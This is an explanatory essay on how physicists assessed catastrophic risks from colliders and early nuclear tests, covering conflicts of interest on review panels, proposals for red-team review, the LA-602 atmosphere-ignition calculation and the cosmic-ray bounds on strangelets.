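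Remarks by two of the LHC reviewers give some evidence of their stake in the outcome. Johnson quotes a 2008 talk in which Mangano said that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place", and that the physicists had to fight for its survival themselves. Ellis told Cartlidge that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", although he thought the community had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate its case. A reviewer who considers the answer obvious has little reason to spend months looking for flaws in it, though Ellis may have been right about the physics and was speaking after the work was done.

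Kapusta defended the RHIC panel by pointing out that its two experimentalists had never, to his knowledge, belonged to the same collaboration, and that its two theorists had never written a paper together before. This shows that the members were independent of one another, but Posner's complaint was that they all wanted the same machine to run. Kapusta's better argument is that physicists relish challenging their colleagues' ideas, calculations and measurements. If a physicist can build a reputation by proving another one wrong, a shared interest in the machine may not matter much.

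### What the physicists found in each other's work

The RHIC debate offers a test of Kapusta's argument, because a second group, three theorists at CERN, was working on the same question. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz published their results in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999).

The Brookhaven panel had applied the cosmic-ray argument to strangelets by pointing to the survival of the Moon. The CERN theorists had seen a flaw in the standard form of this argument, because a strangelet made on the Moon, unlike one made at RHIC, might be moving so fast that it would break up before it could do harm. They offered a different bound, based on how often stars explode. In their revised paper of May 2000, Jaffe and colleagues showed that this bound was also flawed, because a strangelet might last long enough to be dangerous in a laboratory but decay long before a star could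 absorb it. The panel removed the sentence saying that cosmic rays provided "ample reassurance" about strangelets and now relied on theory.

So two groups of insiders, both convinced that RHIC was safe, had publicly weakened the best observational arguments for its safety. The CERN theorists also calculated that the safety margin for ALICE, the heavy-ion experiment planned for their own laboratory's LHC, was about 50,000 times smaller than RHIC's, and they advised further work on it. All of this counts in Kapusta's favor. Johnson remarks that CERN's defense of RHIC was not necessarily selfless, since CERN had a similar experiment coming, but Dar and colleagues could have left ALICE out.

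The second hole, though, seems to have come from elsewhere. Jaffe and colleagues thank Walter Wagner, the *Scientific American* reader who had asked about black holes, and Kent for correspondence about short-lived strangelets. Calogero noticed that in the May 2000 version this acknowledgment was in the reference list, but nothing in the text pointed to it. The passage itself credited the idea only to "others".

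Both groups, seven physicists in all and several of them eminent, missed a more elementary mistake. They had described their bounds as far more comforting than the numbers justified. After Kent pointed this out, the Brookhaven panel corrected its paper and thanked him, as scientists should. But the laboratory controlled what the public saw, and Kent found that in April 2003 its website was still directing readers to the original version. He also knew of no attempt to seek fresh authorization on the basis of the revised one.

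The two groups were hardly adversaries. The CERN theorists thank Jaffe and Maiani, Jaffe for discussions, and the Brookhaven panel thanks all three CERN theorists for sending their paper and corresponding about it. Each group criticized an argument for RHIC's safety, but neither disputed that RHIC was safe. A physicist can certainly gain by refuting a colleague's argument, but we can't tell from the RHIC exchange whether one would gain by publicly saying that the field's newest machine should stay off.

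Journals also screened papers on the risk. According to Calogero, *Nature* declined the CERN theorists' paper because the topic was not of sufficient general interest, then published a reassuring commentary on the same subject. He thought this looked like an attempt to manage public opinion. That seems too harsh, because *Nature* rejects most submissions and had asked to know when the paper would appear elsewhere. The paper's quick acceptance at *Physics Letters B* is more troubling. The journal received it on November 2, 1999, and accepted it on November 3, which would have left any outside referee almost no time to check the calculation, even though everyone's life depended on it in principle.

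### Red teams and blue teams

Calogero proposed a remedy that does not require anyone to be disinterested. It would give some of the experts the job of arguing for danger. The procedure he describes would run roughly as follows:

1. The institution engages two groups of competent experts, and does so before it has spent so much money that cancellation would be exceedingly wasteful.
2. A blue team tries to make an objective assessment.
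3. A red team acts as devil's advocate and makes a genuine effort to prove that the experiment is dangerous, using only sound scientific arguments.
4. The blue team answers the red team's case. It might show, for instance, that the case needs too many far-fetched assumptions or too broad a definition of "dangerous".
5. The two teams compare their analyses and debate them in front of whoever has to decide. Preferably they finish with a probability, or a range of them.

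A red team is useful mainly because its members have an incentive to find problems during the exercise, even if they like the experiment as much as anyone else. A second team also makes it less likely that everyone will overlook the same scenario.

Calogero did not draw up a budget for this, but he said he would feel "puzzled and disturbed" if spending on the study of the risk came to less than a few percent of spending on the experiment. For the LHC, which Cartlidge puts at €6.3 billion, 3 percent would be €189 million, probably more than theorists could usefully spend. If the red and blue teams each had five physicists working full time for a year, at €150,000 apiece, the total would be €1.5 million, or about 0.02 percent of the cost of the machine. The teams would still put in about two hundred times as much labor as the Bevalac committee did in its day and a half. A delay would cost more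 than the teams if the red team found something late and a finished collider had to wait while the blue team answered it.

No collider review seems to have used the red-team method. Writing about RHIC, Calogero said that as far as he knew nobody had really followed it, and he regarded all the existing analyses as the work of blue teams. In 2008, CERN had one group write the case for safety and another check it, but assigned nobody to argue the other side. The nearest substitute was for reviewers to make pessimistic assumptions themselves, as Dar and colleagues did throughout. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee praised Giddings and Mangano for taking the worst case wherever the evidence was uncertain. This is a good habit, but reviewers will leave out the worst cases that don't occur to them. Members of the public who objected to the LHC did some of a red team's work without its resources.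 Johnson doubts that many people had both the training and the incentive to go through the Giddings and Mangano paper in detail.

The strongest objection comes from Jaffe and colleagues, though they were not discussing red teams. They found that a critic who may make assumptions that "bend, if not break, the laws of physics" can defeat any purely observational argument for safety. A determined red team could always invent one more odd property for the strangelet. Calogero's fourth step is meant to deal with this, but someone still has to judge when an assumption is too far-fetched. If the judge is an administrator or a politician, the better debater may win. Don Lincoln, a physicist at Fermilab, told Cartlidge he had a similar worry about settling such questions in court, where the result might depend on "a silver tongue".

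### Evidence from other fields

As Calogero understood it, the builders of nuclear power plants more or less follow his procedure. Those who plan the plant organize the blue team, and those who must authorize it organize the red team. He does not say how many errors the red teams have found.

The evidence is better for the problem that red teams are supposed to solve. Johnson describes a case from a history of bias in physics by Monwhea Jeng. Researchers were looking for free quarks, which should carry a fraction of the usual unit of electric charge, and their calculations matched the expected fractions extremely well. They then repeated the work "blind", adding a random number to the data and removing it only when all the calculations were finished, so that no one could tell along the way which choices led toward the expected answer. The match disappeared. A researcher who looks for mistakes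 only until the answer seems right will produce the same effect without cheating.

The same tendency led to deaths in the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. A piece of foam had struck the shuttle during launch. The accident investigators found that managers, under pressure to keep to a tight launch schedule, concentrated on information suggesting that the strike was not a safety problem, as they expected and hoped. Johnson imagines similar pressure on the people who reviewed the LHC in the last months before it started. He has no direct evidence, but the timing is consistent with it.

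Neither case compares an adversarial review with an ordinary one. The quark researchers corrected their bias without an opponent, by hiding the answer from themselves, but that seems hard to do in a safety review, where the desired answer is obvious from the start. The *Columbia* inquiry shows what can happen when nobody with authority argues that the danger is real, but not how often a red team would have prevented it. The biologists who studied mirror bacteria came closer to testing adversarial review, since they asked one specialist after another to refute their alarm. This suggests that experts can find a good deal when someone tells them exactly what to attack. It is still only one favorable example, and the case for red teams rests more on what people know about incentives than on any count of errors.

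### When the best experts want the experiment

People usually defend insider panels by saying that nobody else understands the physics. Calogero concedes much of this, noting that the most knowledgeable experts are often the most eager to see the results. Excluding Lee from the Bevalac committee would have removed one of the two people who came up with the idea of super-dense matter. If Marburger had excluded everyone with an interest in heavy-ion physics, he would have lost Jaffe and Sandweiss, and a panel from outside the field might have missed a real danger or spent months investigating an imaginary one.

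The argument is sound, but it only supports including insiders on a panel, not excluding everyone else. Finding a flaw in an argument takes less specialized knowledge than building the argument. Kent is a quantum physicist and Wagner had no post in the field, yet both apparently helped to expose the flaw in the supernova bound. The mistake about what the bounds meant did not involve nuclear physics, and a competent risk analyst would probably have spotted it quickly. A sensible review would have put a risk analyst on the panel, along with a physicist from another specialty whose work did not depend on the collider. Someone other than the laboratory's director would have written the question, and the laboratory would have had to publish corrections as prominently as the original report.

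The timing of a review also affects its independence. Kent wanted serious research on the risks well before any experiment, and told Cartlidge he would prefer it before anyone built the machine. At that stage the reviewers' colleagues have not yet spent ten years working on it. Johnson quotes Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, on the human instinct "not to tear down projects once they are built". RHIC was complete when Marburger's panel reported, and the LHC was within months of starting when the 2008 group finished. The Bevalac committee was poorly documented and reported to one of its own members, but its timing was better than that of the other two reviews. It met about three years before the laboratory first accelerated uranium, when Harvey could still have dropped the plan without abandoning a finished machine.

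## Testing a mechanism against known physics: igniting the atmosphere

In July 1942 a group of theorists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists eight participants, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. The group also considered a much larger weapon, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would start fusion in a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air.

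*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) contains the transcript of a 1991 interview in which Bethe described what followed. Teller pointed out that two nitrogen nuclei could collide and turn into oxygen and carbon, releasing a lot of energy. Oppenheimer called this "a terrible possibility" and left to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". He thought that Teller soon agreed, and that Oppenheimer did too after he returned.

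Oppenheimer went by train, and Compton drove him to a vacation home on a lake in Michigan, where they could talk in secret. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton later wrote that they had discussed the hydrogen in the oceans as well as the nitrogen in the air. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount from Compton's memoir that the two men concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the world was safe. By Bethe's account, Compton never saw Bethe's calculation or the better later ones, so the idea was "still spooking in his mind" after the war.

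### What the physicists knew before Trinity

At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski. Time's *The Work of Many Men* quotes Teller as writing that Konopinski proved even a fusion bomb "could not ignite the atmosphere or the ocean". He and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report on it in 1943. Meanwhile, experimenters at the University of Notre Dame were secretly studying how electrons and radiation interact with matter. Wiescher concludes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* that their results confirmed Compton's estimate of how fast a fireball would radiate its energy away.

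Before the first test, code-named Trinity, the physicists had some experimental support for the rate at which hot air would lose energy, but none for the rate at which it would gain energy, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Bethe nevertheless told Horgan that the answer had been "absolutely clear". Teller was a little less emphatic. In October 1945 he wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". But he was arguing that a fusion bomb would be safe, so it suited him to make Trinity look riskier by comparison.

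Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Los Alamos, recalled that a man asked him shortly before the test to check arithmetic on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming found the arithmetic correct but said he could not vouch for the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen. The man replied that he wanted the arithmetic checked, not the physics. Hamming told a friend how much this bothered him, and the friend said, "no one will ever blame you."

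On the morning of July 16, 1945, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe took this as a joke to relieve the tension. He was worried instead that the bomb would fizzle, because he had helped design the part that started the chain reaction. The flash was so large and lasted so long that James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had ignited.

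The fullest surviving version of the argument is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a classified report that physicists usually call LA-602. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin finished it thirteen months later, on August 14, 1946. It probably resembles the reasoning of 1945, but no one can tell how closely. They also finished it three weeks after the first underwater test, the kind of explosion that Percy Bridgman had questioned in March, though Bethe had published a short article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that month on whether air or water could explode.

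### Gains against losses

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy, at every temperature a bomb could conceivably produce. They looked for a temperature at which the two rates were equal, which would be the ignition temperature of the air.

The average energy gain per second for each nitrogen nucleus is

gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

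where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimeter of air (about 4 × 10¹⁹) and Q is the energy that one reaction releases. The cross section σ is the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, and v is the speed at which they approach. The brackets mean an average over all the speeds found at a given temperature. The factor of one half avoids counting each pair of nuclei twice.

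The three men did not know σ, so they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever they had any doubt. Their main assumptions were:

| Quantity | Assumption | Why it was pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per reaction | 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) every time, from fusion into magnesium and a helium nucleus | Many reactions would release less |
| Cross section | 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters), the full geometric size of the nuclei | Nuclei that touch do not always fuse |
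| Where the energy goes | It stays where the reaction happened | Fast particles carry some of it away |
| What absorbs the energy | Other nuclei first, and electrons only afterwards | Some goes straight to the electrons, which radiate it |

They calculated the gain in two ways. In the more extreme version, they assumed that the nuclei had a cross section of 2 barns at any speed, as if they did not repel each other. In the other, they allowed for repulsion, which slow nuclei can overcome only by quantum tunneling, in which a particle occasionally passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to get over. George Gamow had worked out the odds of tunneling in 1928, and he and Teller had used them in the 1930s to study how stars burn.

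The heated air loses energy when its hot electrons, which have separated from their atoms, swerve past nuclei and emit X-rays that escape through the air. The nuclei then reheat the electrons, which radiate that energy too.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of energy loss to energy gain the "safety factor". At the lower temperatures they considered, where repulsion between nuclei prevents nearly all fusion, radiation removed energy thousands of times faster than fusion supplied it. The ratio fell as the air got hotter, because many more nuclei had enough energy to fuse. It reached its lowest value, about 1.6, just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. By their formula, fusion at 10 MeV would give each nucleus about 1.3 million MeV per second, and radiation would remove a little over 2 million. At still higher temperatures the gain leveled off, so it never exceeded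 the loss.

They called the 1.6 "disquieting", and the margin would have been thin if a bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. The helium nuclei from the reaction travel about 57 meters through air before stopping, so most of them would escape from a smaller fireball and take their energy with them. A sphere of air 57 meters in radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, which have an average energy of 15 MeV each at a temperature of 10 MeV. Heating the nuclei alone would take the energy of more than a million Trinity bombs. The three physicists estimated that at most 1 percent of a bomb's energy would heat the air this way, so a bomb would need more than 100 million times the energy of Trinity.

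They also considered ways the atmosphere might ignite more easily. If the nitrogen turned into oxygen and carbon, as Teller had first suggested, the products would stop sooner and a sphere of 7 meters would be enough. But this reaction would release less energy, so the safety factor would be higher. A fusion bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb of the same power, because less of its energy would go into radiation. Steam from the oceans would supply hydrogen nuclei that could react with nitrogen, but they found this would add too little energy to change the result.

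Finally, a fire big enough to trap its own X-rays would put more of its energy into radiation. An X-ray crossing a large cloud of hot electrons tends to gain energy by bouncing off them, which leaves less for the nuclei. Physicists call this bouncing Compton scattering, after the same Arthur Compton who was still worried about the bomb. The three authors concluded that it would make a chain reaction in air impossible, even with bombs far larger than any then planned.

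The ending is more cautious. They wrote that there remained "the distant probability" of some "less simple mode of burning" that their calculation did not cover. Some later retellings misquote this as "the distinct possibility", which makes them sound much more worried than they were. They added that even a fire that went out after a few hundred meters might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. In their last sentence, they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

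### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for *American Weekly*, a Sunday magazine. He told her, in a quote reprinted by Inside Science, that it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Buck also reported that he had decided not to go ahead if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the three-in-a-million figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Some AI researchers have since proposed a "Compton constant" for the probability of losing control of an advanced AI.

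Adrian Kent looked into the figure for *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* and could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce it. He found the argument against ignition convincing, but saw nothing in LA-602 that resembled a probability or could be used to calculate one.

If the inputs to the safety factor are correct, any value above 1 means that the fire goes out, and 1.6 is as safe as 1,000. A probability would have to come from doubts about the inputs. Someone would need to estimate how likely it was that nitrogen fused more than 1.6 times as readily as the three men assumed, and how likely it was that a bomb could heat the necessary volume of air to 100 billion degrees. The three men gave no odds for either, and they had deliberately chosen inputs that were too high, so a reader cannot treat those inputs as best guesses and add a margin of error.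 Nobody had described the "less simple mode of burning", so there was nothing to calculate. The ratio would also not account for an overlooked reaction, like the one that made the Castle Bravo test of 1954 far more powerful than predicted.

In April 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the puzzle through an intermediary. Bethe answered that the analysis was definitive and allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities, because no plausible bomb could create the conditions for ignition. He suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large".

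Bethe had given a different explanation in 1976, when he wrote that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton. Kent doubts that, since Compton could easily have corrected her and would have wanted to defend himself against the charge of gambling with humanity's future. But Compton had only about three years to correct her before he died in 1962, so his silence is only moderate evidence that she understood him. Still, the quotation fits what Bethe told Horgan, that Compton had heard the alarm in 1942 but never seen the calculations. Compton most likely did give Buck the number, which expressed how much risk he thought he would have accepted and was not based on a calculation.

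### Later measurements

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure reactions such as nitrogen fusion. Alexander Zucker, who ran the experiments, recalled that for security reasons no one told him directly why the government wanted the results. The nuclear astrophysicists Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his coauthors had assumed. Later data suggest that the fusion cross section probably never exceeds about 1 barn, half the value used in 1946. With that change alone, the smallest safety factor would rise from 1.6 to about 3.

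The safety margin for temperature is much larger. Wiescher and Langanke estimate that the air around a nuclear explosion reaches a few million degrees, less than one ten-thousandth of the danger point in LA-602. At that temperature, nitrogen nuclei have far too little energy to overcome their repulsion, so they very rarely fuse. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton test in 1961, about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, didn't come close to igniting the atmosphere.

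In 1975, the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley raised the question again, warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of an "ultimate catastrophe" and asking for a modern recalculation. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published one in 1979. They asked what it would take for a nuclear explosion to spread, and concluded that it could not spread through the air or the oceans under any circumstances. An ocean with twenty times the actual concentration of deuterium might burn, but only after an explosion of 20 million megatons.

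Wiescher describes Teller's original cross section as a crude estimate that was most likely a reliable upper limit. A crude estimate was enough because the 1946 physicists did not need to know how readily nitrogen fuses, only a value that the true cross section was unlikely to exceed. In an interview for Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024), Wiescher said that people in the early test program did not know how reliable their models were, and that in hindsight the models were "pretty good". He noted one oversight, which was that neutrons from the bombs turned nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14 that spread through the living world. The physicists were looking for a runaway release of energy, but this reaction had lasting effects without one.

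### Writing for colleagues and writing for the public

The 1946 report and the 1999 RHIC review reach similar conclusions in very different tones. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote for people who could follow the equations, called their safety factor disquieting, and asked for more research. John Marburger's four reviewers put "disaster scenarios" in quotation marks in their title, opened with six pages for general readers, and moved the physics to appendices. Physics Today quotes their conclusion that the feared mechanisms were "firmly excluded".

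In 2002 Robert Jaffe, one of the RHIC reviewers, told Shameer Shah, an MIT student writing a thesis on the episode, that no scientist who understood the physics had ever seen the slightest threat. He described the review as an attempt to take seriously people's fears of science they did not understand. His remarks give some support to the view that the RHIC review was public relations and the atmospheric one was an investigation. But Bethe had been just as sure about the atmosphere, and he laughed at the idea when Horgan raised it. LA-602 also states its conclusion in the abstract. The RHIC report differs from LA-602 in having no comparable admission of what it left open.

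Public pressure probably accounts for some of this. The *Sunday Times* doomsday story had already included John Nelson's admission that he couldn't prove there was no risk, and the phrase "distant probability" in the official report would have invited the same treatment. The bomb designers also faced that pressure when they spoke in public. Admiral William Blandy, who commanded the 1946 tests, promised in a speech that the bomb would not start a chain reaction in the water, and he didn't mention any need for further research. According to Wiescher, he also said it would not destroy gravity.

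Secrecy alone did not make people candid or careful. In a secret letter to Fermi in October 1945, Teller wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a fusion bomb igniting the atmosphere. He was answering questions he expected about a weapon he wanted the government to build. Ten months later, he signed a report for other physicists that listed unresolved questions. The physicist Sam Cohen remembered Teller telling a Los Alamos audience that the world was safe from a fusion bomb by about a factor of ten, then saying with a grin, when asked about the accuracy of his data, that they might be off by the same factor.

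Timing matters at least as much. By August 1946 five atomic bombs had exploded without igniting the air, and a warning about much larger bombs did not threaten anyone's immediate plans. The RHIC reviewers were writing about a finished machine that was waiting to start, so any doubt they admitted could have been used to argue for delay. Scientists can still publish doubts before a machine is finished, as the three CERN theorists did about ALICE.

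The secrecy around LA-602 also caused problems that a public report would have avoided. Compton, a Nobel laureate whose specialty was central to the answer, went on worrying because the calculations never reached him, and people still repeat the number he gave Buck. When Dudley raised the alarm again in 1975, Bethe told readers that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition, but they could not check the full argument because, by Wiescher and Langanke's account, the government did not declassify LA-602 until 1979.

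## Testing a mechanism against nature's record: strangelets at RHIC

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew which reaction might be dangerous and could set an upper limit on its rate. Physicists who worried about vacuum decay (a collapse of empty space) or strangelets (a new form of matter) had no such reaction to measure. They relied instead on the cosmic-ray argument, which has turned out to work much better for vacuum decay than for strangelets.

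### Hut and Rees

The Soviet theorist Lev Okun studied the fate of a universe in a metastable vacuum in 1974. In *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow*, he recalls that thinking about collisions reassured him. The astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees quantified the idea in 1983.

In *Vacuum Stability*, Hut explains that cosmic rays hitting the upper atmosphere can produce collision energies of about 10¹⁵ electronvolts, which accelerators might exceed later this century. So he and Rees estimated the number of much rarer events, in which two of the most energetic cosmic rays meet head-on in space at energies 100,000 times higher. They based the estimate on the density of such particles, the size of the target each presents to the other, and the extent of the region from which a bubble of new vacuum, traveling at the speed of light, would have reached us by now. They got about 100,000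 collisions. Since empty space had survived them all, an accelerator with lower collision energies should do no harm.

*Bounds on extra dimensions from micro black holes* (2018) repeats the count with data from the Pierre Auger Observatory, a large cosmic-ray detector, and finds only a few thousand collisions, because the most energetic particles are scarcer than Hut and Rees assumed. The lower count matters little for present machines, because the LHC's collisions have millions of times less energy, and collisions at that energy are far more common in nature. Ellis and colleagues estimated that the universe had already carried out the equivalent of the LHC's entire planned program about 10³¹ times.

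A more basic limitation is that cosmic rays almost always collide in pairs. Collisions of many particles at once may matter for vacuum decay, and *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023) concludes that there has never been a collision of about 1,000 cosmic rays at one point at the energies where the vacuum might be unstable. No collider comes close to producing such a collision either, but cosmic rays could not be used to argue that a machine designed to produce one was safe.

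Hut extended the count to heavy nuclei in a talk at Brookhaven in September 1983, when RHIC was still a proposal. His estimate was the basis for the 10⁴⁷ iron collisions that John Marburger's reviewers later compared with RHIC's program. The comparison works well for vacuum decay because a bubble would spread at the speed of light however fast the debris was moving. It is much harder to apply to strangelets, because a strangelet would have to stop before it could absorb matter.

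### The theoretical case against dangerous strangelets

Jaffe and colleagues relied more on theory than on evidence from cosmic rays, and they argued separately against each of their four conditions for danger.

The mechanism requires strange matter to be stable in bulk. Nobody can calculate reliably whether it is, because the forces between quarks become simple only at densities higher than strange matter would have. In rough models those forces are repulsive on average, which tends to make the matter less stable. The reviewers called stability "unlikely, but not impossible", while Dar and colleagues thought the models left the question open. A strangelet would have very little charge for its mass, so one as heavy as 100 protons might have a charge of only seven and behave chemically like an unusually heavy nitrogen atom. Experimenters had looked for such atoms in ordinary matter and found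 none, which was some evidence against stability.

Small strangelets should be less stable than large ones, because of the same surface effects that make light nuclei less stable than iron. Estimates disfavored strangelets lighter than about 10 to 30 proton masses. Crude models of strangelets up to about 100 proton masses produced some that would last for a while, but none long enough to be dangerous. Two gold nuclei together contain 394 protons and neutrons, so collisions at RHIC had enough material for heavier strangelets than these models covered.

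A strangelet's charge depends on its mix of quarks. An up quark has a charge of +2/3, while down and strange quarks have −1/3 each, so equal numbers of the three cancel out. Strange quarks are heavier, which should make them slightly scarcer and leave the lump positive. Stronger forces between the quarks would favor strange ones and could turn the charge negative, but they would also tend to break up the lump, so strangelets are less likely to exist in models adjusted to make them negative.

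Finally, a collision has to produce the strangelet. The reviewers repeated a comparison with making an ice cube in a furnace, since the fireball would be far hotter than anything so loosely bound could easily survive. They also used a model of how often particles flying out of a collision stick together, fitted to data from the AGS, an older and weaker accelerator at Brookhaven. In this model each additional proton or neutron makes a lump about 50 times rarer, and each strange quark makes it about 5 times rarer again. A strangelet as heavy as 20 protons with a charge of −1 needs 22 strange quarks. Nearly every collision makes a lump of two particles, so the yield is about

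0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

or one strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions, compared with the 2 × 10¹¹ that RHIC would produce in ten years.

That result is less precise than it looks. The first version of the review, issued by Jaffe and colleagues in October 1999, used two models to predict how often collisions would produce a positive strangelet with a mass of 20 and a charge of 2. The sticking model predicted one in 10⁴³ collisions, and a model that treats the fireball as a hot gas in equilibrium predicted one in 2 × 10²⁷. These differ by a factor of 5 × 10¹⁵, although RHIC would be extremely unlikely to make a strangelet in either model. Both predict fewer strangelets at higher energies, so if there was a danger, it should have been greater at the older, lower-energy machines. The one exception was a speculative process called distillation, in which a fireball would cool by slow evaporation and leave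 strange quarks behind. Evidence from CERN suggested that real fireballs blow apart instead.

The reviewers wrote that a positive strangelet would pose no hazard whatsoever. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Adrian Kent pointed out that gravitational pressure inside the Sun could overcome the electrical repulsion that makes a positive strangelet safe on Earth. People send spacecraft toward the Sun, and one could carry a strangelet there if engineers built it with parts reused from a particle detector. Kent considered the danger small but worth handling carefully.

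### Counting collisions on the Moon

The reviewers chose the Moon because it has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its iron-bearing rock directly. Most cosmic rays that reach the Earth hit light nuclei in the air instead. About 5 × 10¹² iron nuclei strike the lunar surface each second with at least the energy of the AGS beam. The reviewers used the lowest iron content measured at six Apollo landing sites, about 1.2 percent of the atoms in the soil. Multiplying the two gives 6 × 10¹⁰ iron-on-iron collisions a second. (The first version had 2 × 10¹³, which was inconsistent with its own total.) Over 5 billion years, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ seconds, this comes to roughly 10²⁸ collisions.

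If each collision has a probability *p* of making a strangelet that consumes everything around it, the Moon's chance of surviving *N* collisions is about e^(−Np). If *N* is 10²⁸ and *p* is 10⁻²⁷, that chance is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The Moon's survival is therefore good evidence that *p* is smaller than 10⁻²⁷. It is much weaker evidence against a *p* of 10⁻²⁸, because the Moon would then have had a 37 percent chance of surviving, as Kent noted in 2015 in an addition to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Even if *p* were 10⁻²⁷, RHIC's whole program would have about a 2 in 10¹⁶ chance of causing disaster.

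But these were iron nuclei at AGS energies, and RHIC would collide gold at much higher ones. Energetic cosmic rays are rarer than slow ones, and nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron. A strangelet made on the Moon might also break up before it stopped. The reviewers allowed for this by dividing their counts by a million:

| Cosmic ray and target | Energy | Collisions in the Moon's lifetime | Count after allowing for break-up |
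|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron | AGS | 10²⁸ | 10²² |
| Iron on iron | RHIC | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Gold-like on iron | AGS | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ |
| Gold-like on iron | RHIC | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ |

The last figure equals the number of collisions planned for RHIC, so in that case the Moon's survival is no reassurance. Collisions between gold nuclei, the closest match to the experiment, are rarer still.

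### Why fast strangelets might break up

The break-up problem, which Dar and colleagues had raised, is that a strangelet from the middle of a cosmic-ray collision would hit the lunar rock at nearly the speed of light, and each impact with another nucleus could tear it apart.

By the reviewers' own formula, a strangelet's chance of stopping intact falls steeply as its speed rises. Their typical dangerous strangelet, with a mass of 20 and a charge of −1, has about a one in six chance from a tenth of the speed of light, but only about 3 in 10²⁴ from half the speed of light. The same problem affects the evidence from older accelerators. NA50, an experiment at CERN that fired lead nuclei at a stationary target, had already produced about ten times as many collisions as RHIC would in ten years. Those collisions did not destroy the Earth, but any strangelets from the middle of them would also have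 been moving fast.

Jaffe and colleagues thought it "bizarre" to suppose that strangelets came only from the exact middle of a collision. They expected strangelets to form mainly among the fragments of the original nuclei, and some of those fragments would be slow on the Moon. If so, the Moon still provides useful limits. The factor of a million in the table comes from the most pessimistic version of this assumption that they tried.

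Kent saw that the argument could fail even if its claims about the speeds were right, because it also assumed that iron was a fair substitute for gold. Calogero gave an example of how that assumption could be wrong, in which strangelets are stable only above a mass of about 300 protons. Two iron nuclei have a combined mass of 112, and a gold and an iron nucleus have 253, so neither pair could make a stable strangelet. Two gold nuclei have 394, which would be enough. If the threshold were there, all four rows of the table would be irrelevant.

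### Stars instead of the Moon

Dar and colleagues looked for natural collisions that more closely resembled those in a collider. Cosmic rays sometimes meet each other in space, and when two heavy nuclei with nearly equal energies collide head-on, the debris can be slow. The surrounding gas would stop a slow strangelet within a few million years. The gas would eventually collapse into a star with the strangelet inside, and the strangelet would consume the star.

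They worked out how often this should happen:

1. In a cubic centimeter of our galaxy, over 10 billion years, suitable collisions would produce about 10⁻⁴¹ × *p* slow strangelets, where *p* is the probability that one collision makes a slow strangelet.
2. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimeters of gas, so it would contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets.
3. A galaxy has about 25 billion stars. If strangelets destroyed them at this rate, there would be about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* extra explosions a year.
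4. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and could hardly have overlooked a new kind that added half as many again.

So *p* must be below about 10⁻¹⁹, which puts the risk over RHIC's lifetime at less than 2 in 100 million. Dar and colleagues also considered a star that died too slowly to look like a supernova. Such a star would still release its energy, and enough of them would outshine the normal stars. This argument gave the same limit, although Calogero found their model of a slow death unconvincing.

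They had made pessimistic choices about which collisions to count, but the limit varies with the cube of the highest speed at which a strangelet can survive. They assumed that speed was a tenth of the speed of light, by analogy with ordinary nuclei. If it were a hundredth of the speed of light, the limit would be a thousand times weaker.

The loophole for short-lived strangelets was more serious because it covered such a wide range of lifetimes. A strangelet in space has to last millions of years to end up in a star, but one made at RHIC would need to last only about a ten-millionth of a second to leave the beam pipe and stop in the surrounding material.

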